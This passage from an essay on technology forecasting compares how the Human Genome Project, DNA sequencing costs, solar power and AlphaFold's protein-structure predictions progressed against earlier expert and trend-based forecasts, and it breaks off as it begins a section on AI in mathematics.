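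### Did critics see failure at 1%?

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil has made the project a standard illustration of exponential growth. O'Keefe (2007), in *The smartest (or the nuttiest) futurist on earth*, heard him tell an audience that only 1% of the genome was done after seven years and that critics called the goal impossible. He said seven yearly doublings then finished the job on schedule. In a talk printed the same year, Kurzweil (2007) describes sceptics saying "I told you this wasn't going to work" after seven and a half years.

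His numbers are roughly right. The project reached 1.3% after about six and a half years and 2.7% after seven. From then until November 2001 the finished share doubled about every eleven months. Someone who had assumed one doubling a year from May 1997 would have expected completion 6.2 years later, in the summer of 2003, and it came that April. (Another version of the story has 2% done after ten years, by which time the draft was complete.)

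The critics are harder to find, since Kurzweil names none and the objections Kushner raised in the 1980s were mainly about cost and usefulness. At the midpoint, insiders were worried but not dismissive. JASON found it "sobering" that capacity would have to double every 18 months for seven years, and reported that most observers thought meeting the deadline would require significant advances in technology. No alternative to Sanger's method was ready, so JASON advised improving that method in the short term, and the laboratories did so.

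Other insiders were more cheerful. About halfway through the project, DOE wrote that researchers were optimistic about finishing on time and within budget. In 1998 two laboratories that had completed 3.3% of the genome between them were confident about the rest, and the project's leaders brought the deadline forward when only 6% was finished. But Russo's *Stepping Up Mouse Sequencing* uses the word "disappointment" for the 10% that the centres had produced when they began to scale up. The word appears in its account of a talk by Bob Waterston, who ran one of the centres.

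So the people running the project had done Kurzweil's calculation themselves. They treated each doubling as something they had to pay for and organise, and might not achieve. The episode fits the argument from exponential growth but gives little support to the argument from surprise, because the experts closest to the work expected to succeed.

### The cost of a genome

Since 2001, NHGRI has published the cost of sequencing at the centres it funds. Its staff estimate the "cost per genome" by multiplying what the centres spend to read a million letters by the length of the genome and the number of times each letter has to be read. NHGRI explains that the figure includes labour, chemicals, overheads and the cost of machines spread over three years, but leaves out the development of new technology and most of the later analysis. The estimate for October 2005 was $13.8 million, while the dog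 genome, which is about as long as the human genome and was published that year, actually cost around $30 million.

The halving time is the length of a period divided by log₂ of the factor by which the cost fell.

| Period | Cost at start | Cost at end | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95.3 million | $7.1 million | 20 months |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.1 million | $7,743 | 5 months |
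| October 2011 to May 2022 | $7,743 | $525 | 33 months |

Across the two later periods together the cost halved about every 13 months. For comparison, Moore's law, the long-run trend in computer chips, is a doubling of computing power every two years. (The final value comes from DataHub's copy of the data. Wetterstrand and LoTempio print $562.)

The fall in cost became so steep because the centres changed method in January 2008. A capillary machine read 96 fragments at a time, each in its own tube. The new machines hold millions of fragments on one glass surface, without tubes. The machine copies each fragment in place to make a small cluster. It then adds dyed letters, and one attaches to each copy and blocks any further letter. A camera photographs the whole surface to read one letter of every fragment at once. The machine then washes away the dyes and blocks and adds the next letter, for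 up to about 150 cycles.

With this method, engineers could cut costs by packing clusters more tightly and taking sharper pictures, so the number of letters per run grew much faster than the cost of a run. Between October 2007 and October 2008, the cost of reading a million letters fell about a hundredfold, from $397 to $3.81. The cost per genome fell only about twentyfold, because the new reads were so short that each letter had to appear in 30 of them instead of six. Reads that short would also have been very hard to assemble from scratch. Laboratories place them by comparing them with the sequence from the Human Genome Project, so the cheaper genomes still depend on that project.

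Extrapolating the trend would have failed badly at both turning points. In October 2007, a halving time of 20 months implied that a genome would cost about $1,200 in 2028, but the cost fell to that level in 2015. The five-month halving time in October 2011 implied a one-dollar genome by early 2017, but the cost barely moved between 2012 and early 2015, while one company, Illumina, dominated the market. It then fell by two thirds in a single quarter after Illumina released a faster system. Kurzweil said in his 2007 talk that exponential growth is smooth, with "no discontinuities". McElheny's *The Human Genome Project +5* described the geneticist Maynard Olson in 2006 as longing for another "lurch", a word that fits the data better.

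Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* republishes the NHGRI figures and still ends in 2022. In *The Race to Affordable Next-Generation Sequencing Costs* (2024), the manufacturer Complete Genomics claimed a cost of under $100 per genome, but a seller's claim is not comparable with NHGRI's accounts.

Heavy use came later than the fall in cost. Yearly output at the NHGRI centres first passed 20% of its peak in 2015, 38 years after Sanger published his method and 12 years after the project ended. Worldwide use is still growing, so by the same measure sequencing may have matured later in the world as a whole, or may not have matured yet.

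### Why medicine did not keep pace

In 2001 Collins and the geneticist Victor McKusick predicted that by 2010 people could be tested for their risk of as many as a dozen common conditions, and that by 2020 there would be gene-based drugs for diabetes, high blood pressure and mental illness. Companies were selling such tests in 2010, but most results changed a customer's estimated risk only slightly. Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* quotes the *New York Times* reporter Nicholas Wade, who wrote in 2010 that medicine had "yet to see any large part of the promised benefits".

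By 2020 sequencing was routine in some parts of medicine. Doctors used it to choose drugs for certain cancers, to diagnose rare inherited diseases and to screen pregnancies from a blood sample. Studies of people with unusual versions of one gene, PCSK9, had led to a new type of cholesterol drug. Moderna had a vaccine in a human trial about nine weeks after Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020. But most of the predicted drugs for common diseases had not arrived. Newer diabetes drugs such as semaglutide came from research on gut hormones that began before the genome project.

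Two examples from Kurzweil's talk show how hard it was to turn a biological finding into a treatment. He praised torcetrapib, a heart drug that blocks a single enzyme, for its results in early trials. According to a footnote in the printed version, its maker stopped developing it in 2006 because too many patients died in the final trials. He also expected drugs within five to ten years that would switch off a gene in fat cells and let people eat as much as they liked without gaining weight. Switching off the gene had worked in animals, but no such drug reached the market in that time.

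The genetic causes of common diseases turned out to be harder to find than many geneticists had hoped. Hundreds of genetic differences may each raise the risk of diabetes slightly, and many of them lie outside genes, where their effects are hard to work out. JASON had compared genetic data in 1997 to an opera in a language the audience does not understand. Kurzweil later conceded that finishing the sequence was only the start of the "even more daunting" job of understanding it.

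Even fully understanding a disease's cause may not lead quickly to a treatment. In the 1950s, scientists traced sickle-cell disease to a single change in one protein, but British regulators did not approve the first gene-editing therapy for it until 2023. Researchers had to find a way to alter the right cells safely, and then test it in patients over several years. Cheaper sequencing does little to shorten those steps. If finding a gene takes two of the fifteen years needed to develop a drug, finding it instantly would still leave thirteen years of work.

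Hospitals also pay for more than NHGRI's cost estimates include. They need higher accuracy than researchers do, and for cancer they may read each letter of DNA more than 90 times. Someone then has to interpret the result. *Cost or price of sequencing?* (Grosse and Gudgeon, 2021) distinguishes what sequencing costs a laboratory from the price a health system pays, which matters when deciding whether a test is worth buying.

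By October 2011 the cost of sequencing a human genome had fallen more than ten-thousandfold in ten years, but most of the treatments that had helped to justify the project did not yet exist. In 1997 a forecaster who knew how much of the genome had been sequenced, and how quickly that amount was doubling, could have predicted when it would be finished to within a year. Nobody could forecast treatments this way, because nobody knew how much of the work of curing a common disease consisted of reading DNA. A forecast for AGI based on a single measure, such as computing power or a test score, has the same weakness unless there is evidence of how much of the remaining work that measure covers.

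## Solar power and the forecasts it beat

A solar cell turns light directly into electricity, with no fuel or moving parts. AT&T's Bell Laboratories made the first practical one in 1954, but solar cells didn't supply a public grid commercially until almost forty years later. In 2025 they produced over 8% of the world's electricity. The price of solar panels has fallen fairly steadily, by about 10% a year since 1980, whereas the price of DNA sequencing fell in sudden drops. Yet the organisations that advise governments on energy projected, year after year, that solar power's growth was about to level off.

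### From a laboratory cell to the grid

Physicists had known since the late 1870s that light produces a current in selenium. The Bell scientists used silicon instead, and in 1955 a panel of their cells powered telephone lines in Georgia. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) puts the 1956 price at $256 for each watt a panel could produce in full sunlight, or about $1,910 in 2013 money. At $1,910 a watt, enough panels to light one 60-watt bulb would have cost more than $100,000. Solar cells made sense only where there was no power line, as on the satellite Vanguard I, launched in 1958.

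*How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?* (Gross, Hanna and colleagues) dates the first commercial supply of solar power to a grid to 1991, when Germany began its "1,000 roofs" programme. The government paid 70% of the cost, and by 1995 the programme had put about 2,100 systems on private homes, with a total capacity of 5.3 million watts. In 2025 the world added that much solar capacity every five minutes. The 37 years between the Bell cell and the German programme were the longest such delay among the 13 technologies in the paper.

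Solar power was slow to mature. Gross and colleagues took Germany's 2015 solar capacity as its peak. Capacity passed 20% of that level in 2009, which would make the time to maturity 55 years, but Germany has installed much more since 2015, so the true date is later. World capacity reached about 2.8 trillion watts in 2025, according to PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA* (2026). It passed a fifth of that around 2019, 65 years after the Bell cell, and this date will also move later as long as capacity keeps growing.

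Solar power grew quickly in its later decades. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) calculate that the energy from solar cells grew by an average of 44% a year for thirty years, doubling every 1.9 years. For most of that period, the total was still too small to matter to power system planners.

### What forecasters projected

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises the governments of mostly wealthy countries, publishes a *World Energy Outlook* every year with several scenarios for the coming decades. The researcher Auke Hoekstra plotted the solar projections from successive editions against actual installations. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes how each edition in his chart starts from the latest yearly figure, which is higher than the one before, and then holds installations at roughly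 that level. Actual installations appear as a steep curve, and the projections branch off it as nearly horizontal lines.

A forecast that holds annual solar installations flat soon becomes too low if they are compounding. The industry installed about 135 gigawatts (GW, or billions of watts) in 2020, according to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*, and 605 GW in 2025, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). A flat projection from 2020 would have been too low by a factor of 4.5 after five years.

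The table sets some projections from the IEA and others beside the outcomes so far.

| Made in | Forecaster | Projection | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | IEA, high-renewables scenario | 16% of electricity in 2050 | Over 8% in 2025 |
| 2015 | Extrapolation of past growth | 20% of all energy by 2027 | Roughly 2% in 2025 |
| 2019 | BloombergNEF | 124 to 157 GW added in 2021 | Its own range later rose to 160 to 209 GW |
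| 2019 | Wood Mackenzie | At most 125 GW a year through 2024 | About 540 GW in 2024 |
| October 2025 | IEA, main forecast | Nearly 600 GW in 2025 | 605 GW |
| 2025 | IEA, Current Policies Scenario | Average of 540 GW a year to 2035 | 605 GW in 2025 |

BloombergNEF and Wood Mackenzie are research firms that sell forecasts to investors, and theirs had also been too low. By 2019 the solar industry had lost patience with the IEA. That October, PV Tech's *Is the IEA continuing to downplay global solar growth?* (2019) argued that the agency's solar forecasts should carry a warning notice.

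The forecast in the second row of the table erred in the other direction. In 2015 Farmer and Lafond extended solar energy's exponential growth and projected that it would supply 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027. Electricity supplies only about a fifth of all energy used, so solar power's 8% of electricity in 2025 was roughly 2% of all energy. That share would have to grow tenfold in two years to meet the projection. Farmer and Lafond offered it as a simple extrapolation and said that they had not yet tested methods for forecasting production. In 2025 their projection was further from the truth than the IEA's most optimistic scenario.

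The IEA's more recent projections are much higher. *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals* (Evans and Viisainen, 2024) reports that the IEA's 2024 outlook projected that solar output would quadruple by 2030 and that solar would become the largest source of electricity by 2033. Quadrupling in six or seven years requires growth of 22 to 26% a year, and output grew by about 27% in 2025.

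The IEA still forecasts a flat line for annual installations. pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025) reports that the agency expects the world to install 3,600 GW between 2025 and 2030. If that covers all six years, the average is 600 GW a year, almost exactly the figure for 2025. This time the IEA gives specific reasons. It cut its forecast for renewable growth in the United States by almost half after policy changes there, and it expects a slowdown in China. It may be right, because all growth of this kind slows eventually.

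### Wright's law

In 1936 Theodore Wright, an American aeronautical engineer unrelated to the Wright brothers, described how the cost of building an aeroplane fell as manufacturers built more of them. His rule, now called Wright's law, is

C = C₀ · Q^(−b)

where C is the cost of one unit, C₀ is the cost at the start, Q is cumulative production as a multiple of what it was at the start, and *b* sets how quickly the cost falls. Every time Q doubles, the cost shrinks to 2^(−b) of its previous value. The learning rate, the percentage saved with each doubling, is therefore 1 − 2^(−b).

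A learning rate of 20%, roughly that of solar panels, corresponds to a *b* of 0.32. After ten doublings, manufacturers have made 1,024 times as much as at the start, and the cost is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the original.

Each doubling of cumulative production requires as much new production as everything made before it, so the time ten doublings take depends on how fast production grows. If cumulative production doubles every two years, ten doublings take twenty years and the cost falls by about 11% a year. If it doubles every five years, they take fifty years and the cost falls by only 4% a year. Cumulative production of solar power doubled close to every two years for three decades, which fits the observed fall in cost of about 10% a year.

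Cheaper panels attract more buyers, and more production makes panels cheaper still. But someone has to pay for the early doublings in production, before the product can compete, and for solar panels that was mainly governments. From 2000 Germany guaranteed panel owners a high price for their electricity, and Chinese manufacturers built large factories to meet the demand. Way and colleagues point out that cumulative production is an easily measured stand-in for things that lower costs, such as research and accumulated effort, rather than a cause itself.

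### Tests on past data

Moore's law also has a general form, in which the cost of any technology falls by a fixed percentage each year, however much of it people make. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested both laws and four others on 62 technologies, including transistors, chemicals and beer. It used hindcasting, which means making a forecast using only data from before a past date, then checking it against what followed.

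Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was close behind. The two are hard to tell apart because production of nearly every technology in the data grew exponentially. When production grows at a constant rate, a fixed saving each time production doubles is also a fixed saving per year. A formula that combined the two laws fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison.

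They also measured how forecast errors grow over time. They defined the error as the logarithm of the ratio between forecast and outcome, and found that its square root rose by about 0.025 for each further year ahead. Using data up to 2009, they forecast that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two either way, and 2 cents in 2030, with an expected error of a factor of about five.

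Farmer and Lafond derived a formula for the error from a simple model. They assumed that the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a constant average amount plus a random shock of typical size K. A forecaster estimates the average from the last *m* yearly changes and projects it *τ* years ahead. The expected squared error, measured in units of K², is then

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

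The *τ* inside the bracket comes from random shocks, which accumulate over time. The *τ*²/*m* comes from a small error in the estimated trend, and it dominates at long range because a wrong slope adds to the forecast's error every year. With *m* = 5, the squared error is 2.4 after one year, 20 after five, 60 after ten and 200 after twenty. The typical error is the square root of this, so it grows about ninefold between the first year and the twentieth.

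They checked the formula against 6,391 hindcasts, up to twenty years ahead, for 53 technologies. The squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicts, because years of fast or slow progress tend to cluster together. Once they allowed for this, the errors grew much as the model predicted. For solar panels, which had a 33-year record, the typical error twenty years ahead is a factor of about three. Their central forecast for 2030 works out at about 15 cents a watt, down from 82 cents in 2013, with a 5% chance that panels would be no cheaper than in 2013.

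The technologies that improved fastest also improved most erratically. Of the 53 technologies, DNA sequencing had the steepest average fall in cost and the largest swings around that average. Trends are therefore least reliable for the fast-improving technologies that the argument about AGI depends on.

Way and colleagues forecast energy costs using a version of Wright's law with error ranges. Earlier work had tested this method on 50 technologies with about 6,000 hindcasts, up to twenty years ahead, and the errors were about as large as the method predicted. But Wright's law gives a cost only for a stated level of production, so someone still has to forecast production, which the IEA and its critics got wrong.

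Doyne Farmer is an author of all three studies, and their data overlap heavily, so they are not independent confirmations. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also finds that when one of the two laws gives a forecast that is much too high or too low, the other usually does as well.

### Why the official projections stayed low

The IEA's defenders say its scenarios were never predictions. A scenario based on current policies shows what would happen if governments changed nothing, but governments kept adding subsidies. When that condition isn't met, the projection can be sound even if the world turns out differently.

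This is a fair defence of any single scenario, but it doesn't explain the whole record. Way and colleagues found that projected costs were consistently too high even in the IEA's most favourable scenarios, which assumed the strongest climate policies and the fastest technical progress. They also collected 2,905 projections from nine academic teams of how quickly the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020.

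| | Yearly fall in cost | Share of the 2010 cost left in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Average projection | 2.6% | 77% |
| Upper limit of all projections | 6% | 54% |
| Actual | 15% | 20% |

If the projections covered a reasonable range of futures, some of them should have been too optimistic, but none was. BloombergNEF and Wood Mackenzie also can't defend their projections as a range of possible futures, because their customers were paying for predictions.

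Forecasts underestimated solar partly because of how academic teams build their models. Many of these models use Wright's law and look for the cheapest way to supply energy over a century. Buying solar panels now makes them cheaper later, so without constraints the models would build them impossibly fast. To prevent this, modellers cap how fast solar can grow and set a floor below which its cost can't fall. Both limits lead the models to forecast less solar power. Way and colleagues show that real costs repeatedly fell below these floors, and they know of no evidence that a floor exists. They accept that there must be some limit to how fast the world can install panels, but nobody knows what it is.

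The methods also worked well for most of what the IEA forecasts. A peer-reviewed check of every *World Energy Outlook* from 1993 to 2022, described in pv magazine, found that the projections of total energy demand were largely accurate but those for solar were far too low. Energy demand changes by a few per cent a year, so it is usually safe to assume that next year will resemble this one. The IEA probably carried that assumption over to solar, the one source for which it was badly wrong.

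Caution explains only part of the error, because solar costs also fell unusually fast in the 2010s. At the long-run rate of 10% a year, the cost in 2020 would have been 35% of the 2010 cost, but it was actually 20%. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of the field, reports a comparison on six energy technologies in which individual experts and formulas based on Wright's and Moore's laws all tended to underestimate how fast costs would fall. But across the wider range of technologies that Farmer and Lafond tested, long-range forecasts based on the trend tended to overestimate progress slightly.

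### Nuclear power and other limits

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 because their costs showed no clear improvement. One of these was nuclear electricity, whose cost in the United States doubled or tripled over the period they studied, even as the industry gained experience. For several decades, forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three. Institutional forecasters were thus too optimistic about nuclear power, though they had underestimated solar power, and someone listening to them in 1970 had no simple rule for telling which way they would be wrong.

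Removing those 13 technologies also makes the remaining forecasts look better than they would have at the time. To judge whether a technology was improving, Farmer and Lafond used its full record, including the years that the hindcasts were supposed to predict. They report that their results barely change when they vary which data they include. But a real forecaster has to decide early whether a technology will improve steadily. Way and colleagues write that the costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant after inflation. Capturing carbon dioxide and storing it underground, for example, has not become cheaper in fifty years of commercial use.

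The data include almost no failures. Nagy and colleagues included a technology only if they could find at least ten consecutive years of cost and production figures, and a product that never found buyers leaves no such record. Gross and colleagues deliberately chose successes. The tests therefore show that a technology that has improved steadily for some years will probably keep improving, but they provide little evidence about the chances of a technology that has just appeared.

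The cost may also fall for only one part of what people need. A panel produces nothing at night, and the wiring, labour and storage that turn panels into a dependable supply have not all become cheaper at the same rate. In the IEA's Current Policies Scenario, installations stall mainly because grids have difficulty absorbing the power, pv magazine reports.

The laws also apply only to a product that stays the same while its price changes. A watt of solar capacity did the same job in 2025 as in 1956, so people could plan for a lower price. AGI would be a new ability, and the laws do not forecast new abilities. Before 1954 nobody could have used Wright's law to predict the Bell cell, because there was no production or cost data to extrapolate from.

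## Predicting protein structures

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, often several hundred of them, that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can work out the order of the amino acids from DNA, so cheap sequencing gave them millions of protein sequences, but finding a single shape by experiment still took months or years. In 2020 DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, entered a program called AlphaFold 2 in a blind contest. The program predicted most of the shapes about as accurately as experiments could measure them.

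Forecasters had a test score to extrapolate, rather than a price as with solar panels. The field had recorded this score every two years since 1994.

### The folding problem and CASP

The most common experimental method is to grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and reconstruct the shape from how they scatter, but many proteins are hard to crystallise. DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020) compares the 180 million protein sequences in the main public database with about 170,000 structures from experiments, or roughly one structure per thousand sequences.

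In 1972 the biochemist Christian Anfinsen argued in his Nobel lecture that a protein's sequence should determine its shape. If so, a computer could in principle work out the shape from the sequence. Cyrus Levinthal had estimated in 1969 that a typical protein could fold into 10³⁰⁰ shapes, too many for a computer to check in the lifetime of the universe, yet some proteins fold within milliseconds.

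Several groups reported rapid progress in the early 1990s. According to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021), some of it may have been illusory because the researchers already knew the structures they were "predicting". In 1994 John Moult of the University of Maryland and others therefore set up a blind contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction). The organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have just worked out, or soon will, but have not published. Teams receive only the sequences and usually have three weeks to submit predictions. Independent assessors then compare these with the experimental shapes without knowing which team sent which.

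The main score runs from 0 to 100. The assessors lay the predicted shape over the real one and calculate the percentage of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). The score is the average of the four percentages. If 40% are within 1 ångström, 60% within 2, 80% within 4 and all of them within 8, the prediction scores 70. A random model gets 20 to 30, and one above 50 usually has the right overall fold. Moult considers a score of about 90 comparable to an experimental result, since experiments have errors too.

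### Scores on the hardest proteins

The easiest targets have a close relative whose structure is already known, so a team can use that structure as a template. The hardest have no detectable relative among the known structures.

| Contest | Score on the hardest targets |
|---|---|
| 1994 | Essentially random |
| 2016 | 52.9 |
| 2018 | 65.7 |
| 2020 | 87.0 |

The 2016 and 2018 figures, from CASP's website, are averages of the best predictions from any team. The 2020 figure is AlphaFold 2's median. Its median across all targets, easy and hard, was 92.4.

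After the second contest, in 1996, one assessor joked that "failure can no longer be guaranteed". Scores improved until about 2002, then overall progress nearly stopped for more than a decade. Lupas and colleagues, who helped to assess the 2020 contest, recall that some people in the field wondered whether anyone would ever solve the problem. DeepMind won when it first entered, in 2018, but several other teams also improved sharply that year. In 2020 DeepMind was far ahead. Its AlphaFold 2 usually scored above 80 even on the hardest targets, while the next-best models of those proteins scored below 60.

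A straight line from a random score of 25 in 1994 to the 2016 result would have reached 90 in about 2045. A line through the 2016 and 2018 results would have reached it in 2022, much closer to what happened. But extrapolating from the latest jump can also mislead. The contest's accuracy score for protein complexes, in which several chains fit together, almost doubled between 2020 and 2022, then hardly rose in 2024.

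In DeepMind's announcement, the Nobel laureate Venki Ramakrishnan says the advance came "decades before many people in the field would have predicted". He said this after the event and cited no forecasts. A 2008 decision by the organisers of CASP, the field's main test, is better evidence of what experts believed. They added a category for refining rough models because they thought data-based methods would reach a limit and that atomic accuracy would require simulating the physics. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, conclude that this assumption was apparently wrong.

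They were also surprised at the time. In August 2020, before the assessors knew whose predictions they were judging, one of them, Nick Grishin, said that the leading group was either close to solving the problem or cheating. Lupas's laboratory proposed testing the group on a protein from a microbe. The laboratory had tried for almost ten years to work out the protein's structure from X-ray data and failed, so there was no answer to copy. Starting from AlphaFold 2's prediction, it solved the structure easily.

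### What AlphaFold 2 took from sequences and structures

Different species carry slightly different versions of the same protein, usually with nearly the same shape. Suppose two amino acids are far apart along the protein's chain but touch once it has folded. If a mutation makes one larger, the protein may stop working unless the other becomes smaller, so over millions of years the two positions tend to change together. A program can line up hundreds or thousands of related sequences, look for such pairs, and infer which parts of the chain touch.

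Scientists had this idea before CASP began, but for years it worked badly, because if A touches B and B touches C, A and C also tend to change together even though they don't touch. From about 2010, new statistical methods dealt with this by considering all the pairs at once. Neural networks then improved on those methods by treating the grid of possible contacts as an image. For the best team, the share of predicted contacts that were correct rose from 27% in 2014 to 47% in 2016 and 70% in 2018.

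This percentage was the closest thing the field had to Fermi's *k*. It nearly doubled two years before scores jumped in 2018, so it gave some warning. But it did not noticeably rise between 2018 and 2020, when AlphaFold 2 made the largest advance.

The first AlphaFold predicted the distances between amino acids, and a separate step then found a shape to fit them. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes how DeepMind replaced these steps in AlphaFold 2 with a single network that goes from the sequences to the positions of all the atoms except hydrogen. The network holds one table of related sequences and another of pairs of amino acids, and repeatedly uses each to update the other. Its design also reflects the geometric rule that if amino acid A is close to B and B is close to C, A can't be far from C. The last stage turns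 the table of pairs into a shape, and the network then runs again with its output as an additional input.

The known structures served mainly as training examples. The network predicted a protein's shape, and the training procedure adjusted the network to reduce the error. The network learned patterns in how chains bend and pack together that researchers had not managed to write down as rules. AlphaFold 2 can also use a relative's structure as a template, but this helped only a little. In 2020 the best scores fell from about 95 for the easiest targets to about 85 for the hardest.

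### Fifty years of deposited structures

The training examples came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive to which researchers have sent their structures since 1971. Nobody had collected the structures to train a neural network. The archive's 170,000 or so entries in 2020 covered about 100,000 different proteins. Even if each protein had taken one person only six months, the total would be 50,000 person-years of work. Lupas and colleagues put the public investment behind the data at many billions of dollars.

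The fast stage lasted about four years counting from the start of DeepMind's project, or about two counting from its first contest entry. Training the final network took a few weeks on the equivalent of 100 to 200 graphics processors, which the company called modest by the standards of the time. The project drew on an archive that had taken half a century to build.

RNA, a chemical relative of DNA that also folds into shapes, gives an idea of how well prediction works without such an archive. In the 2024 contest, neural networks did no better on RNA than older methods, and both did very badly when no similar structure was available. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) gives a lack of training data as the most likely reason, although RNA may also be harder to predict. The Protein Data Bank released only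 116 structures of RNA alone in 2024.

But data can't fully explain AlphaFold 2's success. Every team in 2020 could download the same structures and sequences, and none of the others came close to it on the hardest targets. DeepMind also relied on attention, a technique other researchers had developed for processing language, and on a large team that worked on one problem.

### From the contest to the laboratory

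DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's method and code in July 2021. A year later it had released predictions for nearly every catalogued protein, more than 200 million of them, in a free public database. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports that, after decades of experiments, known structures had covered only 17% of the amino acids in human proteins. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold 2, and David Baker received the other half for designing new proteins. By then, more than two million people in 190 countries had used AlphaFold 2, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences.

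The 2024 contest is better evidence of how much researchers depend on AlphaFold than a count of its users, because most of the methods entered included some version of it. The best method for individual proteins was another group's automatic server, which combined AlphaFold with more careful selection of related sequences. Scores for individual proteins had almost stopped rising, because the experiments for most targets were not accurate enough to show further improvement.

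AlphaFold 2 also estimates how reliable each part of a prediction is. Jumper and colleagues checked these estimates on 10,795 protein chains whose structures had appeared after the training data ended, and found that they correlated fairly well with the true accuracy (0.76). Users could often tell which parts needed checking by experiment, so the program became a routine tool more easily even though it sometimes makes mistakes.

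Single-protein prediction went from a convincing demonstration to routine use in about two to four years. Biologists already had the sequences, and using the predictions required no new equipment. Reaching routine use took about fifty years when measured from Anfinsen's lecture.

### Motion, mutations and drugs

Many proteins switch between several shapes as they work, and AlphaFold 2 normally predicts only one. The 2024 contest included ten targets with more than one shape. The assessors counted five as partial successes, and only one of those included an accurate prediction of a shape that nobody had seen before.

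The effects of mutations are hard to predict for a related reason. Changing one amino acid can cause a disease, but it barely changes the evidence from related sequences, so AlphaFold 2 tends to predict nearly the same shape with or without the change. But in the 2022 contest, several groups correctly predicted a large rearrangement caused by a single mutation.

Most drugs are small molecules that attach to a protein, so a drug designer needs to know where a molecule will attach and how tightly it will bind. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind released in 2024, predicts where it will attach. In that year's contest, its typical error was just over 1 ångström. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think chemists need about that accuracy, so roughly half of its predictions were good enough. The targets were mostly well-studied proteins, and such methods do much worse on unfamiliar combinations of protein and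 molecule.

Predictions of how tightly molecules bind were far less successful. They scored 0.42 on Kendall's tau, which is like putting 71% of pairs of molecules in the right order when guessing would get 50%. The organisers then gave the teams the true structures and asked them to try again, but the results did not improve, so even a perfect prediction of shape would not have been enough for this part of drug design. *Using generative AI to transform peptide hits into small molecule leads*, a paper from April 2026, still describes experimental structures as the gold standard for starting a drug design.

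Companies have been testing drugs they describe as AI-designed since 2020, when Exscientia and a Japanese partner began a trial of DSP-1181 for obsessive-compulsive disorder. They dropped it after the first stage. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target protein and design the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs. In a 12-week trial of 71 patients, published in 2025, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost 20. The result is encouraging, but the trial was small and short. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill developed using physical simulation and machine learning, succeeded in two large final-stage trials in late 2025.

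By the end of 2025, no regulator had approved a drug that AI had designed from the start. Work on rentosertib and zasocitinib began before DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, so neither is evidence of what AlphaFold has done for medicine. Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of DeepMind that builds on AlphaFold, had hoped to start its first trials in 2025, but at the beginning of 2026 it was aiming for the end of 2026.

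### Solved, or only predicted?

Kryshtafovych and colleagues described the 2020 results as "a solution to the classical protein folding problem, at least for single proteins". Some scientists object that AlphaFold 2 predicts the final shape without explaining how a chain folds into it so quickly, which was Levinthal's puzzle. They add that Anfinsen's claim was about one sequence and the physics acting on it, whereas AlphaFold 2 also uses related sequences from other species.

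Lupas and colleagues call these objections semantic. They think AlphaFold 2 solved the basic problem for most proteins, provided it has access to the databases and the protein folds at all. But they say a sequence determines much more than one fixed shape, including the steps by which the protein folds and how it responds to other molecules. They consider the program a first step on those questions.

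Both sides agree on what the program can do but disagree about what the problem was. CASP's organisers had already announced a solution after the 2018 contest. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* that the new methods "essentially solve the long-standing problem of predicting the fold topology" of single proteins, as long as enough related sequences were available. In 2020 the organisers announced a solution again, this time meaning structures predicted in atomic detail rather than just the overall fold. A 2010 forecast that computers would solve protein folding by 2019 would have been right by the first standard and a year too early by the second. It would still be unfulfilled if the solution had to explain how proteins fold.

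## AI in mathematics from 2021 to 2026

In 2021 the best language model solved about 7% of the problems on a test drawn from American school mathematics competitions. By late 2026 AI systems had produced proofs for several questions that had been open for decades, although specialists have checked some of these proofs much more thoroughly than others. Forecasters wrote down numbers and dates for AI's progress in mathematics in advance, whereas most of the record of what experts expected of flight and fission is anecdotal.

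### Forecasts and outcomes

The earliest of these forecasts concern MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems that a group at Berkeley released in 2021. The group commissioned forecasters that year to predict AI scores on it, as *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (Jacob Steinhardt, 2022) describes. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting world events) how likely AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

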